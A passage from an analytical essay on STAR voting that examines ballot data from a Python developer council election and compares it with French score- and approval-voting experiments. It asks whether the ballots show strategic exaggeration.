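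The individual ballots look different:

| Different ratings used | Ballots | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 | 16% |
| 3 | 9 | 12% |
| 4 | 22 | 30% |
| 5 | 16 | 22% |
| 6 | 15 | 20% |

Fifteen voters gave six candidates six different ratings, so their ballots counted in every possible runoff. Under the random benchmark, fewer than one such ballot would be expected. Another 16 voters tied only one pair of candidates. Twelve voters used just two ratings, compared with about three expected by chance. The average tie rate therefore doesn't show that some people used STAR as a ranking while others used it much like an approval ballot.

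Not all 12 ballots in the second group were strategic. Three used two adjacent ratings, such as 4 and 5, so at most nine, or 12 per cent, consisted only of 0s and 5s. Several of these gave 5 stars to most candidates and 0 to one or two, and Tim thought these voters opposed particular candidates and didn't mind which of the others won. Only one ballot gave a single candidate 5 stars and left the rest blank.

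The French figure for voters who gave only extreme ratings to the five major candidates, 8.7 per cent on the same 0–5 scale, is the closest comparison. Nine ballots out of 74 is not clearly different from that. Tim had expected the runoff to encourage people to use more of the scale than they would under plain score voting, and the ballots are consistent with this, but so are the French ballots, which had no runoff to encourage anybody. (The French also had more candidates to grade, which makes it harder to fill in a ballot without using a middle rating.)

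The two groups also used the ends of the scale at almost the same rate. In the Python election 66 per cent of voters gave at least one 5 and at least one 0, compared with 65 per cent in Hérouville, although the Python voters had been instructed to do so and the French could use the scale as they liked. The French voters who did not use both ends mostly left out the 5. The eight Python voters with the narrowest range gave nobody fewer than 3 stars. Tim had also been inclined to avoid low scores, because a 0 seemed wrong for a competent colleague. His advice may account for some of the full-range ballots, since he had posted a guide recommending 5 for the favourite and 0 for the least liked, and a reader later credited these explanations for how well people had voted.

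Five stars was the most common rating, at 31 per cent, followed by 4 stars at 18 per cent. Most of the candidates had served before and nobody seems to have objected strongly to any of them, so the high ratings are weaker evidence that voters inflated their ratings than they would be in a contested election. Forum users could also put a heart on each candidate's nomination statement, which allows a rough comparison. For five of the six candidates, the number of hearts was within four of the number of 4- and 5-star ratings. The sixth had 49 hearts and 29 such ratings. Hearts were public and some came from people who didn't vote, so the match shows little more than that the high ratings were unsurprising.

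### Why these ballots say little about exaggeration

With six candidates and five seats, only one person could lose. The last two candidates left always meet in the final runoff, whatever their totals, and the loser gets no seat. Star totals determined the pairings in earlier runoffs, but a voter who wanted to keep a particular candidate off the council mainly needed to rate that person at least one star below the others. Voters therefore had almost none of the usual reason to inflate or deflate ratings under STAR, which is to influence who finishes second in the scoring round.

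The STAR Voting campaign agrees that the election wasn't very competitive and that nearly any method would probably have chosen the same people. It regards the election as a gentle introduction for the voters. In a follow-up poll of 30 developers, 87 per cent preferred STAR to approval voting. The election with the best data therefore gave voters the least reason to exaggerate, which limits what it can show about how STAR voters behave under pressure.

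The French experiments have the opposite weakness. Their candidates were serious rivals in a bitterly fought election, but the experimental ballots elected nobody. Baujard and colleagues expect more strategic behaviour if a country adopted score voting, because the media and the parties would then explain how to vote effectively. In an experiment, no party tells all its supporters at once to give the main rival a 0. People usually say instead that voters take a real ballot more seriously, but that is a weaker reason, because a single real ballot hardly ever changes a national result either.

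Cities have used approval voting in binding elections, which provides a little evidence on whether people approve fewer candidates when the result counts. Participants in the French experiments approved about 2.6 candidates out of 10 in 2012 and 2.5 out of 11 in 2017. In Fargo, North Dakota, voters in the 2022 election for mayor approved an average of 1.6 out of 7, according to *Ranked Choice Voting And Condorcet Failure in the Alaska 2022 Special Election*. That is 23 per cent of the candidates, the same share as in the 2017 experiment. The comparison is rough, since the countries and candidates differ and a voter can approve few people for honest reasons, but it gives no sign that voters approved a smaller share of candidates when the result counted.

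A low rate of exaggeration would not guarantee a safe result, since about 5 per cent of voters were enough in Quinn's model of one-sided strategy. The 8.7 per cent in Hérouville who gave the major candidates only extreme ratings would mostly cancel out if spread evenly across the parties, but could decide a close race if concentrated on one side. The published share covers all voters together, so it doesn't show how evenly they were spread.

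A harder test may come from the same programmers. The STAR Voting campaign reports a proposal to use STAR to elect the board of the Python Software Foundation, the non-profit behind the language, whose elections draw more candidates and are more competitive. The 2025 board election, held under approval voting, had 13 candidates for four seats, some controversy and, by Tim's account, one candidate whom a great many voters disliked. With 13 candidates and only six ratings, every voter would have to give some candidates the same rating, and voters would have reason to try to influence who reached each runoff.
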